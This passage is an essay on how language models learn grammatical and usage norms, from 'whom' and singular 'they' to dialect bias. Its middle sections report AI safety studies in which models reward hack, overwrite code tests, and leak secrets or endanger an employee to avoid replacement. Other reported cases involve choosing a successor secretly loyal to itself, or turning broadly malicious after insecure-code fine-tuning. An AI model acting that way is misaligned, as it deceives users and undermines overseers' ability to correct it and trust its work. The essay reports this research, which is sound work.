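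These results count against Katzir's claim that the distinction is entirely foreign to language models. But the probe relied on labels from Wang and colleagues, who marked published sentences as good and damaged ones as bad. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said observation can't provide. It is very safe for "What his , Nelly?" but would be less safe for a sentence that half of all editors would change.

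### Asking for a verdict

Another method is to ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues distrust this method because the answer depends on more than grammar. A model trained on text without the word "grammatical" could fully learn the structure of English and still fail. When Wang and colleagues showed their six base models a few examples and then asked them, the answers were less accurate than the probe on every test.

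Chatbots are better at following such requests. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, gave an early version of ChatGPT 2,355 sentences illustrating 148 contrasts from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. In each contrast, linguists had judged one kind of sentence better than the other. An earlier survey had collected judgments of the same sentences from 936 people. ChatGPT rated each sentence against a reference sentence, rated it from 1 to 7, and chose the better sentence from each pair. The researchers repeated every question 50 times.

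In the choice task, ChatGPT agreed with the linguists on 131 of the 148 contrasts, or 89 percent. By the same statistical test, ordinary speakers agreed with them on 91 percent. Across all the tasks and tests, ChatGPT's agreement with the linguists ranged from 73 to 95 percent. The figure for ordinary speakers gives us a baseline for judging ChatGPT's 89 percent, although Language Log's *Grammatical intuition of ChatGPT* questions the point of separating linguists from laypeople, since their judgments usually coincide.

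ChatGPT and people had similar totals but made different mistakes. ChatGPT's ratings correlated fairly strongly with people's (0.69 and 0.72 in the two rating tasks), but its choices within pairs correlated only weakly with theirs (0.39). On some pairs, more than 90 percent of people picked the sentence that linguists prefer, while ChatGPT picked the other one more than 90 percent of the time. It chose "Who asked who the hell out?" over "Who the hell asked who out?" and "The teacher spoke together after class" over a version with a teacher and a principal. Qiu and colleagues couldn't find a pattern in these failures.

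When rating sentences against the reference sentence, ChatGPT was also more lenient than people towards the ungrammatical ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it may have implicitly corrected some of them before scoring them. They cite earlier work in which ChatGPT was more likely than people to read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as a sentence about giving the daughter a candle. Correcting errors this way helps a chatbot understand careless users, but it also makes the chatbot more lenient when judging grammar.

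ChatGPT is an aligned model, and its training data may also include linguists' discussions of the same constructions. It could therefore judge those sentences correctly without having learned the norm from usage.

### Knowing the error and making it anyway

All these tests use sentences that linguists, or at least the people who built the collections, had already judged grammatical or ungrammatical. That works for slips like "the key are", which speakers themselves reject. It doesn't help with "between you and I" or "Who did you give it to?", because people disagree about whether these are grammatical. A high score on BLiMP therefore doesn't show how a model treats "whom".

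Detecting errors is also different from avoiding them. Just as people may rate "who" as wrong and still say it, a model may contain information that a probe can find but that has little effect on what the model writes. To check, researchers could push a model's internal numbers in the direction that the probe associates with good sentences, let it write, and count the errors. If the error count didn't change, the information would have little effect on the model's writing. Wang and colleagues didn't try this.

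Their probe also reads the model's state at the last token of a sentence, usually the full stop, after any mistake has already appeared. But to avoid writing "The key to the cabinets are", a model needs to keep track of the singular subject "key" until it reaches the verb.

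## What in the training text tells a model which usage is approved?

A model that keeps track of the subject "key" can choose the verb "is", as most writers would. But most writers break the rule in "Who did you give it to?", so to learn that some people want "whom" there, a model needs information that an overall count leaves out. Ordinary text contains a good deal of it. Legal briefs differ from chat messages in many ways at once, and people correct each other, write usage guides, and label some violations, as when an editor adds "sic" after a quoted mistake.

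### Recognizing the kind of text

Suppose that 90 percent of the places where the rule calls for "whom" are in casual text, whose writers use it 20 percent of the time. The other 10 percent are in edited text, which has "whom" 90 percent of the time, partly because editors put it there. The overall share is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27

A model that had learned only this figure would use "whom" about a quarter of the time everywhere, which is far too seldom for a legal brief. It would predict better if its forecast depended on the kind of text. A constant forecast of 27 percent gives an average penalty, as described earlier, of 0.58, while a forecast of 20 percent in casual text and 90 percent in edited text gives 0.48. Training therefore pushes the model towards two separate rates, even if the edited texts aren't labelled.

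The model has to infer from clues whether a passage is edited. Suppose "pursuant to" is 20 times as common in the edited passages as in the casual ones. When the phrase appears, the odds that a passage is edited rise from 1:9 to 20:9, and the best forecast for "whom" rises from 27 to 68 percent. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to 88 percent. A correct "whom" early in a passage is also a clue, and raises the forecast for the next one from 27 to 43 percent.

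Lowering the temperature increases the difference. At 0.2, a model that had learned only the overall rate would write "whom" in fewer than 1 percent of cases, while a model that distinguished edited text from other text would use it in edited text almost every time.

*The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that every language model is a model of some variety of language, meaning a population of texts defined by who produced them, in what situation and when. English is a variety, and so are twentieth-century novels by Scottish women. On this view, the 27 percent figure is for a very broad variety that hardly anyone writes in, and the other two figures are for narrower varieties within it.

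Grieve and colleagues also say that a narrow variety must contain less variation than any broader one around it. For "whom", this is true of the narrower varieties on average, but not of every one. Magazine journalists who used "whom" exactly half the time would be harder to predict than the whole mixture. The paper is a perspective and review, so it doesn't test the idea experimentally. On the practical side, Grieve and colleagues complain that developers rarely describe what their training text represents. A corpus of "American English" written mostly by educated, middle-class white people in coastal cities would give a model a poor idea of how other Americans write.

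A model can learn from context where "whom" is common, but not that usage in those places is the standard. In the example, casual writers avoid "whom" nearly as reliably as edited text includes it, but this difference doesn't show that either group considers the other's usage wrong. Someone who comments "that should be whom" states that judgment explicitly.

### Telling and showing

Such comments might not change how a model writes. A base model trained on "you should say 'whom'" learns to predict that sentence, but it might still write its own questions as it did before.

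Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, tested this by training a model on statements that conflicted with the pattern in its examples. They fine-tuned (further trained) a small chatbot, Llama-2 7B, on conversations in which it gave advice about objects such as broken chairs but refused medical questions about body parts such as ears. They also included plain statements that the chatbot should answer questions about certain other body parts, which never came up in the conversations.

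Meinke and Evans then asked the chatbot about those body parts. After training on the conversations alone, it typically gave a probability of about 1 percent to starting its answer with "Sure" rather than "Sorry". Adding the statements multiplied the odds of "Sure" by about 1.8, which would raise 1 percent to 1.8 percent. (Meinke and Evans report 3 percent, but the shift they measured, 0.58 in the logarithm of the odds, is too small to produce that.) The effect was too consistent to be chance, but it wasn't large enough to matter to a user.

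A second experiment used profiles of fictional teachers. In one version, 80 percent of the teachers from European countries were men and 80 percent of those from African countries were women. Statements then described a country missing from the profiles, such as Italy, as having almost only female teachers. A model that followed the European pattern would make 20 percent of Italian teachers women, and one that followed the statements would make it about 90 percent. The average shift would raise the share of women from 20 percent to about 30 percent for the largest GPT-3 model and about 52 percent for Llama-2 7B. For a GPT-3 model less than 1/400 the size of the largest, it would raise the share to 25 percent, so size made little difference.

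When the statements used only words such as "women" and "men", the effect shrank but mostly remained, so the models weren't simply linking "Italy" with the word "female". Still, the results make it seem less likely that a few usage guides could outweigh a large number of people writing "who".

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, later tested statements that had no contrary examples beside them. They studied reward hacking, a kind of cheating in which a model earns a high score while defeating the purpose of the task. They had a model write two large sets of documents, one describing a Claude that often reward hacks and the other a Claude that never does. Neither set included an example of reward hacking.

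The team then trained base models on one set or the other and gave them tasks likely to elicit cheating. Anthropic's Haiku model cheated in 4.1 percent of responses before this training, 7.2 percent after training on the documents about the cheating Claude, and 2.9 percent after training on those about the honest one. For the largest of a separate series of models, the figures were 4.7, 9.1 and 3.5 percent. Both sets used the vocabulary of cheating about equally often, so vocabulary can't explain their opposite effects. One smaller model didn't cheat more after training on the cheating documents, and another didn't cheat less after training on the honest ones.

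These documents described what Claude does, and the model, which was in effect predicting Claude, moved some way towards that behaviour. Usage guides often work similarly. The statement that careful writers use "whom" describes a group of people, and readers who want to belong to that group take it as advice.

The effects mostly faded when the researchers added a realistic version of the training that turns a base model into an aligned one. The Haiku model trained on documents about cheating tried to overwrite the test checking its code in 0.09 percent of cases, compared with 0.02 percent for a model not trained on them. After the added training, the rate was at or near zero. Small differences in milder forms of cheating sometimes remained.

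### Talk about AI in the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, moved the statements to an earlier stage. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added invented articles, stories and lectures to the ordinary text, making up about 1 percent of the total. These showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's training text and well in the other's.

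The researchers then described situations to each model and had it choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers or users would want. In one situation, the model could build a successor that was loyal to its developers or one that was secretly loyal to the model itself. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The invented documents covered the situations in the first column of results but not those in the second.

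| Training text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most talk of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing the talk of AI helped, but adding accounts of good conduct helped much more, even though all the bad accounts on the web were still there. If the models had only been copying a mixture of good and bad conduct, the removal should have worked fairly well. Tice and colleagues point out that the good documents often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, giving its reasons. The filtered model had seen few examples of an AI making such a choice, whether good or bad. Similarly, a reader learns more about choosing between "who" and "whom" from a guide that prints them side by side and explains the choice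 than from a stack of flawless letters.

The advantage also persisted through further training. After identical post-training, and when prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about good conduct chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. But Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, and choosing between two described actions is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

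In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI then tested the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, a second on as many about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Their results on Tice and colleagues' questions were in the expected order, with smaller gaps than before.

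The ranking disappeared on more realistic tests. In chat, the two copies that had read about AI got similar scores on most measures, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither set. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about bad conduct did better than the one that had read about good conduct. All three had about the same average on tasks where they acted on their own, such as programming problems they could pass only by cheating. OpenAI suggests that reading about misconduct of any kind may make it easier for later training to teach a model what to avoid. If so, the documents drew the model's attention to the difference between good and bad conduct but did not determine which it would adopt.

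### Reasons for the examples

Statements worked better when they explained examples that a model would be trained on anyway. In their first experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a base model on documents that explained an assistant's tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, as a liking for affordable things. They trained another copy on documents that explained the same tastes as a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed those tastes.

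Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both had trained on the same example conversations, which fitted several explanations, and only the documents indicated which one to prefer.

The team then used the method on models that work as a company's email agent and discover that the company may replace them. Some of these models leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. Documents about how the model should behave, followed by example conversations, reduced the rate of such misconduct from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much, but the second model did about as well without the documents when it had enough examples that included written-out reasoning.

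What the documents said about the rules also mattered. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that gave reasons for each rule and one that divided each rule into many more specific ones. Both longer versions reduced misconduct. After training on the bare list, one model reinterpreted a safety rule to excuse a harmful act in 20 percent of cases, and the other did so in 6 percent. Adding reasons cut these rates to 2 percent and zero, and dividing the rules cut them to 12 and 2 percent.

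Someone who knows only that "whom" is correct after a preposition may write "a question of whom pays". The correct word is "who", because it is the subject of "pays". Knowing that "whom" is for objects prevents the mistake.

These results conflict less with Meinke and Evans's than they appear to. In the medical experiment, the examples contradicted the statements, and the model mostly followed the examples. In the cheese experiment, the examples were compatible with both sets of statements, so the statements only had to settle which reading the model adopted. Much of English is like the cheese experiment. Readers of edited prose see plenty of "whom" and can take it as a mark of the object, a sign of formality or an affectation. They can learn from a usage guide which of these its author has in mind.

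Examples sometimes convey a principle that nobody states. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), ten models learned only from the immediate reactions of a character with one core belief. All ten then chose that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often. When asked questions they could answer, models that had learned from a character who felt incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models that had learned from one with the opposite belief.

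Stating the rule can even reduce what a model learns from examples. *Watch and Learn* (2026) trained a model that works with images on examples that followed an unstated rule, and its average score on five tests rose from 59.0 to 76.2. When the researchers stated the rule and removed the examples, the score reached only 61.5. The tests measured how well the model learns from examples, which put training without them at a disadvantage. But stating the rule reduced the gain even when the examples stayed, apparently because the model learned to read the rule and made less use of the pictures.

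### Marking the violations

A teacher's corrections are written on the mistakes themselves, so a student doesn't have to connect the two, as a reader of a separate usage guide usually does. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) marked up a model's entire training text in a similar way. A program scored each sentence, or each line of computer code, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict the text together with the markers. To get it to write, the researchers prompted it with the "good" marker.

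The arithmetic of "whom" shows why this could work. Suppose that "whom" has its overall share of 27 percent and that a checker marks "whom" as good and "who" as bad, but gets one case in ten wrong. Among the sentences marked good, the share of "whom" is

(0.27 × 0.9) / (0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.1) = 77%

The sentences are unchanged and the model still matches frequencies, but the marker is now part of the context, so the frequency it matches after a "good" marker is 77 percent. This is one way a model's violation rate, *m*, can fall well below the rate in its training text, *e*, even at a temperature of 1.

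Korbak and colleagues tested tagging on small models with 124 million parameters. The models' average score for offensive language, where lower is better, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with tags. They ran a similar test on private information such as phone numbers. A third test used PEP 8, Python's style guide, which covers things like spacing and line length. Programmers often break its rules in code that still runs correctly, so PEP 8 is roughly the programming equivalent of a usage guide.

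Tagging also reduced violations of PEP 8. Deleting the worst files reduced them further, but deletion damaged the model's general ability more than tagging did, for both code and private information. Tagging from the start worked better than ordinary training followed by tagging. For private information, a model that saw tags throughout training scored 0.0013, and one that saw them only in the second half scored 0.0018 (lower is better).

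Another argument against deleting violations is that a model may need to see them to recognize them. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed toxic text, such as insults and threats, before training. Their model then produced less toxic text but was also worse at identifying it. Even a filter that kept 99.1 percent of one collection slightly reduced both the model's toxic output and its ability to identify toxic text.

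In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about a billion parameters on clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. Adding them made the models more toxic when nothing was done to reduce toxicity, but it also gave the models a clearer internal representation of toxicity, since simple probes like those used for grammaticality could read it more accurately.

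The researchers then tried several ways of correcting the models. One was a prompt asking for respectful language. Another, called steering, shifts the model's internal numbers away from the direction that a probe associates with toxicity. They also trained some models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one test:

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
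|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on more bad examples was worse before correction but better after every correction in the table. When bad examples made up more than about 10 percent of the training data, the benefit of steering began to shrink. The strong steering that produced the figure of 2.6 also made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

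Nobody had marked the 4chan posts as bad during the original training. The posts could teach the model that abuse is a distinct kind of writing, but the disapproval came later, from the prompt, the preferred answers or the human labels that the researchers used to train the probe. The researchers could have steered the same model in the opposite direction. Similarly, a mixture of casual and edited text could teach a model to clearly distinguish two styles of using "whom" without teaching it which one an editor wants.

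### Insecure code for a lesson

In these experiments, the researchers changed or added to the text around an act. The clearest evidence comes from keeping the act the same and changing only the reason for it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. The model learned to do this, and it also began to give bad answers to questions unrelated to code. For instance, it recommended that AI enslave humanity and gave malicious advice.

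According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of a version published in 2026, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

Betley and colleagues then changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment didn't appear. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) prints examples from both sets. In one, a user asks for a web form where people can enter a short biography. In the other, a user asks for the same form to test a security scanner, with a note that the code contains vulnerabilities on purpose.

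Counting insecure programs would not distinguish the two sets, but the assistant betrays a user who trusts it in the first set and does what the user asked in the second. One plausible reading is that the first set taught the model to play an assistant that harms its users, and that this assistant also had opinions on other subjects. Usage guides rely on the same distinction when they print "between you and I" as an example of what to avoid rather than as part of their own prose.

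Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned the idea into a technique. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on arithmetic problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picked up both habits. But if every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", and the researchers removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

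Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of one in a thousand without an instruction to use Spanish. The penalty is 6.9, and training has to change the model a good deal to reduce it. If an instruction has already raised the probability to 99 percent, the penalty is 0.01, and training has almost nothing to correct. The capitals are still unexpected, so the model learns those. Similarly, a writer who avoids split infinitives because one magazine insists on it may keep splitting them everywhere else.

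The instruction has to describe the habit. Beginning each insecure-code example with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" prevented most of the broad misalignment, as did a sentence saying that the assistant's code often has subtle errors. A similar sentence that mentioned writing code but not the errors had no effect. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the direct instruction, but a matching test with Alice, who wrote in capitals, gave a weaker result.

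Models treated this way still gave misaligned answers on rare occasions, and a later prompt about the security of their code could lead them to give many more. In GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish also interfered somewhat with learning to use capitals, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

All of this was fine-tuning on fixed examples. Anthropic has since used such prompts in reinforcement learning, where a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever scores well. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that Anthropic told a model during training that reward hacking was allowed. Training rewards a successful hack whether the prompt permits or forbids it, but it rewards breaking a rule only when the prompt forbids hacking.

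These experiments mostly involved conduct that the researchers could label without much argument, but English usage is seldom so easy to label. LawProse and the Merriam-Webster editors disagree about "between you and I", and a model can learn to predict both judgments, just as it can learn two different rates for "whom". When a user asks whether the phrase is correct without specifying the audience or setting, the model still has to give an answer.

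## What do models do when the correct form is disputed?

A user might ask a chatbot whether "Hayden left their computer on" is correct when Hayden is one person. Some editors would change "their" to "his" or "her", while others would leave it alone. Hayden may also have asked people to use "they". The chatbot can report that people disagree, but if the user asks it to fix the sentence, it has to pick a pronoun. It may also recommend one form and write another, as people do when they recommend "whom" but write "who".

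### The old disputes

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether language models treat split infinitives, "who" for "whom" or "less" with plural nouns as mistakes. The nearest evidence comes from counts of what models write. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared human and model-written text in several registers. In academic writing, every model split infinitives more often than people did. In conversation, every model moved prepositions to the front more often than people did, the same change Dryden made when he revised his essay.

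So the models split more infinitives than professors do in academic writing, where people are most careful, but followed the old rule against ending sentences with prepositions in casual conversation, where people are most relaxed. They would not have split so many infinitives if they had adopted the usage guides' standards, and simply copying each register would not explain how they handled prepositions in conversation.

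The evidence on "whom" is scarce and old. *A Closer Look at Linguistic Knowledge in Masked Language Models* (2020) hid the relative pronouns in sentences from magazines and academic prose and had three early models fill them in. The models sometimes correctly chose a pronoun that refers to a person but put it in the wrong case.

### Correct, natural or traditional?

Researchers have studied gender-neutral language much more closely. Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models practice what they preach?*, tested two reforms. One replaces "congressman" and "congresswoman" with "congressperson" and is fairly well established. The other uses "they" for a single named person, which is newer and less widely accepted.

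They tested nine models: three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI, three Flan-T5 models from Google and three Llama models from Meta. For the first reform, they used 52 sets of role nouns in sentences like "Casey is a congressperson". For the second, they used 40 sentences like the one about Hayden's computer. They combined each sentence with 40 names. They tested the GPT models on only 12 of the role-noun sets, because OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities the test required.

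For each sentence, the researchers compared the probability of the neutral form with the total for all the forms in its set:

neutral share = P(neutral) / [P(neutral) + P(feminine) + P(masculine)]

Suppose a model gives "congressperson" a probability of 0.0002, "congresswoman" 0.0003 and "congressman" 0.0005. The neutral share is 0.0002/0.001, or 20 percent. The calculation excludes other words that could follow "Casey is a", such as "lawyer".

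In the first experiment, the models received an instruction about what kind of language to use, then had to supply the best word to complete each sentence. Seven instructions named a good quality, such as "correct" or "natural". Others asked the model to sound progressive, liberal or conservative. Six more described values without a political label, for example by asking for inclusive language or language in line with traditional values.

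Watson and colleagues then checked which political instruction produced results closest to those for "correct", "natural" and the other good qualities. For example, if the neutral share for a sentence were 6 percent with the good qualities, 5 percent with "conservative" and 20 percent with "progressive", the good qualities would be closer to "conservative".

For "they", asking for good language had much the same effect as asking the model to sound conservative. For role nouns, the results with political labels were mixed. When the instructions described values instead, the good qualities were closer to the conservative side in almost every case, for both reforms. This was largely because asking for inclusive language, or asking the model not to misgender anyone, raised the neutral share well above what "progressive" had produced. (Two Flan-T5 models are missing from the pronoun results because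 they didn't use "they" more when asked to sound progressive.)

Watson and colleagues call this a conservative bias in what the models treat as correct. But the traditional pronoun is also more common after a name, so a model that ignored the word "correct" and chose pronouns as it usually does would also give results close to those for "conservative". The experiment can't distinguish a model that has learned that "they" is wrong from one that has only learned that it is rare. The difference matters little to a user who asks for a correct sentence and loses the "they".

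### Preaching and practice

The second experiment varied how openly the prompt talked about language. At one extreme, the models simply had to predict the pronoun in "Hayden left ___ computer on". In other versions, the prompt asked for the "most likely" word or the "best" word, or opened with an extra sentence. The table shows the typical share of "they" in the plain sentence for two of the models, converted from Watson and colleagues' regression results:

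| Opening sentence | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4% |
| "You are choosing what pronoun to use." | 32% | 8% |
| "Assume you want to use language that is gender inclusive." | 75% | 7% |
| "Note that Hayden uses they/them pronouns." | 90% | 80% |

The last row is unsurprising, since the prompt practically gives the answer. The second row is more interesting. Its opening sentence mentions that there is a choice of pronoun without recommending one, and this alone made GPT-3.5 about six times as likely to use "they". People also use reformed language more when they are thinking about their words than about their subject, and the models may have learned this from them.

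Asking for the "best" word instead of the "most likely" one also raised the neutral share in all six GPT and Llama models, multiplying the odds by between 1.1 and 1.8, so these models distinguished slightly between a normative question and a descriptive one. But asking for the best word "to refer to Hayden" made most models less likely to use "they", perhaps because this wording drew attention to the gender the name suggests. The Flan-T5 results followed no clear pattern.

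So a chatbot could recommend inclusive language when someone asks about it and then write "his" in the next email it drafts. Watson and colleagues didn't observe this in real conversations, though, and the models they tested are now very old. The largest Llama in their tests had 8 billion parameters, and the GPT models are no longer available.

### How newer models handle "they"

Later tests have mostly measured whether models can handle "they", not whether models treat it as correct. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested how well 20 models recognized and reproduced different pronouns. Most of the large models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, scored above 0.90 out of 1 on "he" and "she". On "they", the best models also scored above 0.90, but the middle group scored only 0.60 to 0.80. On newly invented pronouns such as "xe", even the most advanced models rarely exceeded 0.50.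 Scores fell as the pronouns became rarer, as one would expect if the main limit was how often models had seen them.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, November 2026) compared models with people on 174 uses of "they" from Reddit comments. The task was to decide whether "they" meant several people, an unspecified person ("any expert worth their salt") or one particular person ("our lawyer and their trainees"). Watson and colleagues' sentences are all of the last type, the most disputed.

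The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 86.2 percent for a majority vote among 48 human annotators. Only one of the 73 people in the study beat the model, with 95.7 percent. But Kimi K3 was significantly worse at recognizing "they" when it referred to one particular person than when it was plural, while people recognized both about equally well.

Hartmann's instructions also classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural. The models tended to follow this rule, but many people didn't, either because "everyone" takes a singular verb or because another part of the instructions seemed to class it as generic. Hartmann decided that the people had exposed an inconsistency and revised the categories.

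A model that interprets singular "they" without error may still remove it from a user's essay. Nobody seems to have repeated Watson and colleagues' comparison on current chatbots, so it isn't clear whether they still treat "correct" as meaning "traditional".

### One variety as the correct one

With "they", both sides are usually arguing about the same variety of English, but other disputes arise because the speaker is using a different one. "I ain't doing no dishes" breaks a rule of Standard English and is an error under Lowth's rule about double negatives. But it follows a rule of African American English, where a negative verb regularly takes a negative object, a pattern linguists call negative concord.

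Standard language ideology is the belief that the standard variety is the correct form of a language and that other varieties are faulty attempts at it. Someone can reject this belief and still think Standard English has rules, as Pullum does. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026) argue in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* that chatbots spread the belief without stating it, by treating standard American English as the normal way to write.

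The figures behind this argument come mostly from an earlier experiment, *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024). Fleisig, Smith and colleagues collected about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English and had GPT-3.5 reply to them. They chose ten distinctive features of each variety and counted them in the messages and the replies. The replies had 78 percent as many of these features as the messages for standard American English and 72 percent as many for standard British English. The figure was 16 percent for Indian English, 13 percent for Nigerian, 10 percent for Kenyan, and between 2 and 4 percent for Irish, Scottish, Jamaican, Singaporean and African American English.

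The two high figures are a little misleading because many of the features counted for the standard varieties, such as the "-s" in "that helps", appear in almost any standard reply. GPT-3.5 could therefore score well without imitating its American correspondents. The low figures are harder to attribute to the choice of features. British spelling also became less common, appearing in 45 percent of the British messages but only about 5 percent of the replies.

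Native speakers then rated replies to the eight non-standard varieties as 25 percent more demeaning, 19 percent more stereotyping and 15 percent more condescending than replies to the two standard ones, and said they showed 9 percent worse understanding of the message. The raters also found these replies about 10 percent more respectful, possibly because standard English sounds polite.

Answering in the user's own variety didn't solve the problem. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to match the writer's style, its replies showed more stereotyping and less understanding. GPT-4's imitations showed more understanding, but also 18 percent more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's. One Singaporean called a reply's exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy".

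These two models are old, but newer ones still favour the standard. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models of 14 to 70 billion parameters on 17,479 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard version. All six generally preferred the standard continuation, even after a context in African American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Negative concord was among the strongest triggers of this preference. Part of the preference may be an artefact, because a Gemini model wrote the standard versions, and model-written text tends to be easy for models to predict.

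Speakers of other varieties can also get worse answers. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (2026) asked models the same factual questions in different varieties. The strongest model was most accurate on the standard versions and significantly less accurate on those in African American or Indian English. Similar problems exist outside English. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) describes a study in which models were more likely to associate the Bavarian and Alemannic dialects of German with negative adjectives.

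### Numbers or prestige?

A model might favour standard American English because there is so much of it or because its trainers preferred answers written that way. British English helps to separate these explanations because it has plenty of prestige but less text. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and found that the American forms were favoured in all six collections of pretraining text and all 21 collections of later training data it examined. Models mainly used American forms when asked for English in general, and asking for British English reduced this but didn't reliably prevent it. A model can therefore favour American spellings without anyone having judged the British ones wrong.

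But numbers may not be the whole explanation. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten families of open models through each stage of training. They wrote 287 requests in several varieties and in standard American English, then measured how much of the difference carried over into the replies. A score of 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means they didn't differ at all.

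In OLMo-2-7B, the score for British spelling fell from 0.17 in the base model to 0.06 after training on preferred and rejected answers. The score for African American English was only 0.02 when the base model was continuing a user's text, and it fell to almost zero. So later training strengthened a default to the standard form that the base model already had, which makes sense if the model had learned from edited prose what written answers look like.

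OLMo-2-7B could still produce the other forms. When the researchers asked it to reply in African American English, it used the variety's features at 57 percent of the rate in authentic text, compared with about 1 percent when they didn't ask. Five deployed chatbots also scored close to zero for African American English by default, but they partly answered Nigerian Pidgin in Nigerian Pidgin, with scores from 0.12 to 0.50.

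Kou and colleagues then looked for a preference that might not show in the uniform replies. They took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English, and checked which one preference training had made more probable. In all ten families, training favored replies that matched British or Australian spelling more than replies that matched African American English or Singlish. This held after they adjusted for how probable each reply had been before training. The evidence is weaker than ten out of ten suggests, because they chose this analysis after seeing some of the data. The analysis they had originally planned gave a clear result in only two families.

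Reward models, the programs that score answers during this kind of training, don't appear to penalize every trace of dialect. In tests reported in *The Dialect Tax* (2026), they gave slightly higher scores on average to word fragments found only in dialect text than to those found only in standard text. However, the score for an isolated fragment doesn't show how a whole reply would score.

### The trouble with "delve"

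People's judgments of AI writing can create new disputes about usage. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, reviews the argument over "delve", a respectable word that ChatGPT became notorious for overusing. In a large collection of online news, "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words from 2018 to 2022 and 4.7 times in 2023. In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham posted that he had noticed the word in an email, and called it a sign of ChatGPT's work. His post drew more than 17 million views.

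Many Nigerians and other users of English outside Britain and America replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing for years. Later that month, two commentators traced "delve" to African workers who had helped train ChatGPT, and one argued that the word was common in Nigerian business English. Ugwuanyi found little support for this in the news collection. The phrase was most frequent there in countries such as Malaysia and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top.

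People began to object to "delve" just as it became more common. No usage guide had banned the word, and they objected because of who they thought was using it. Ugwuanyi sees the same habit in older complaints about African and Asian English, where readers treat an unfamiliar but correct word as a sign that the writer is incompetent or cheating.

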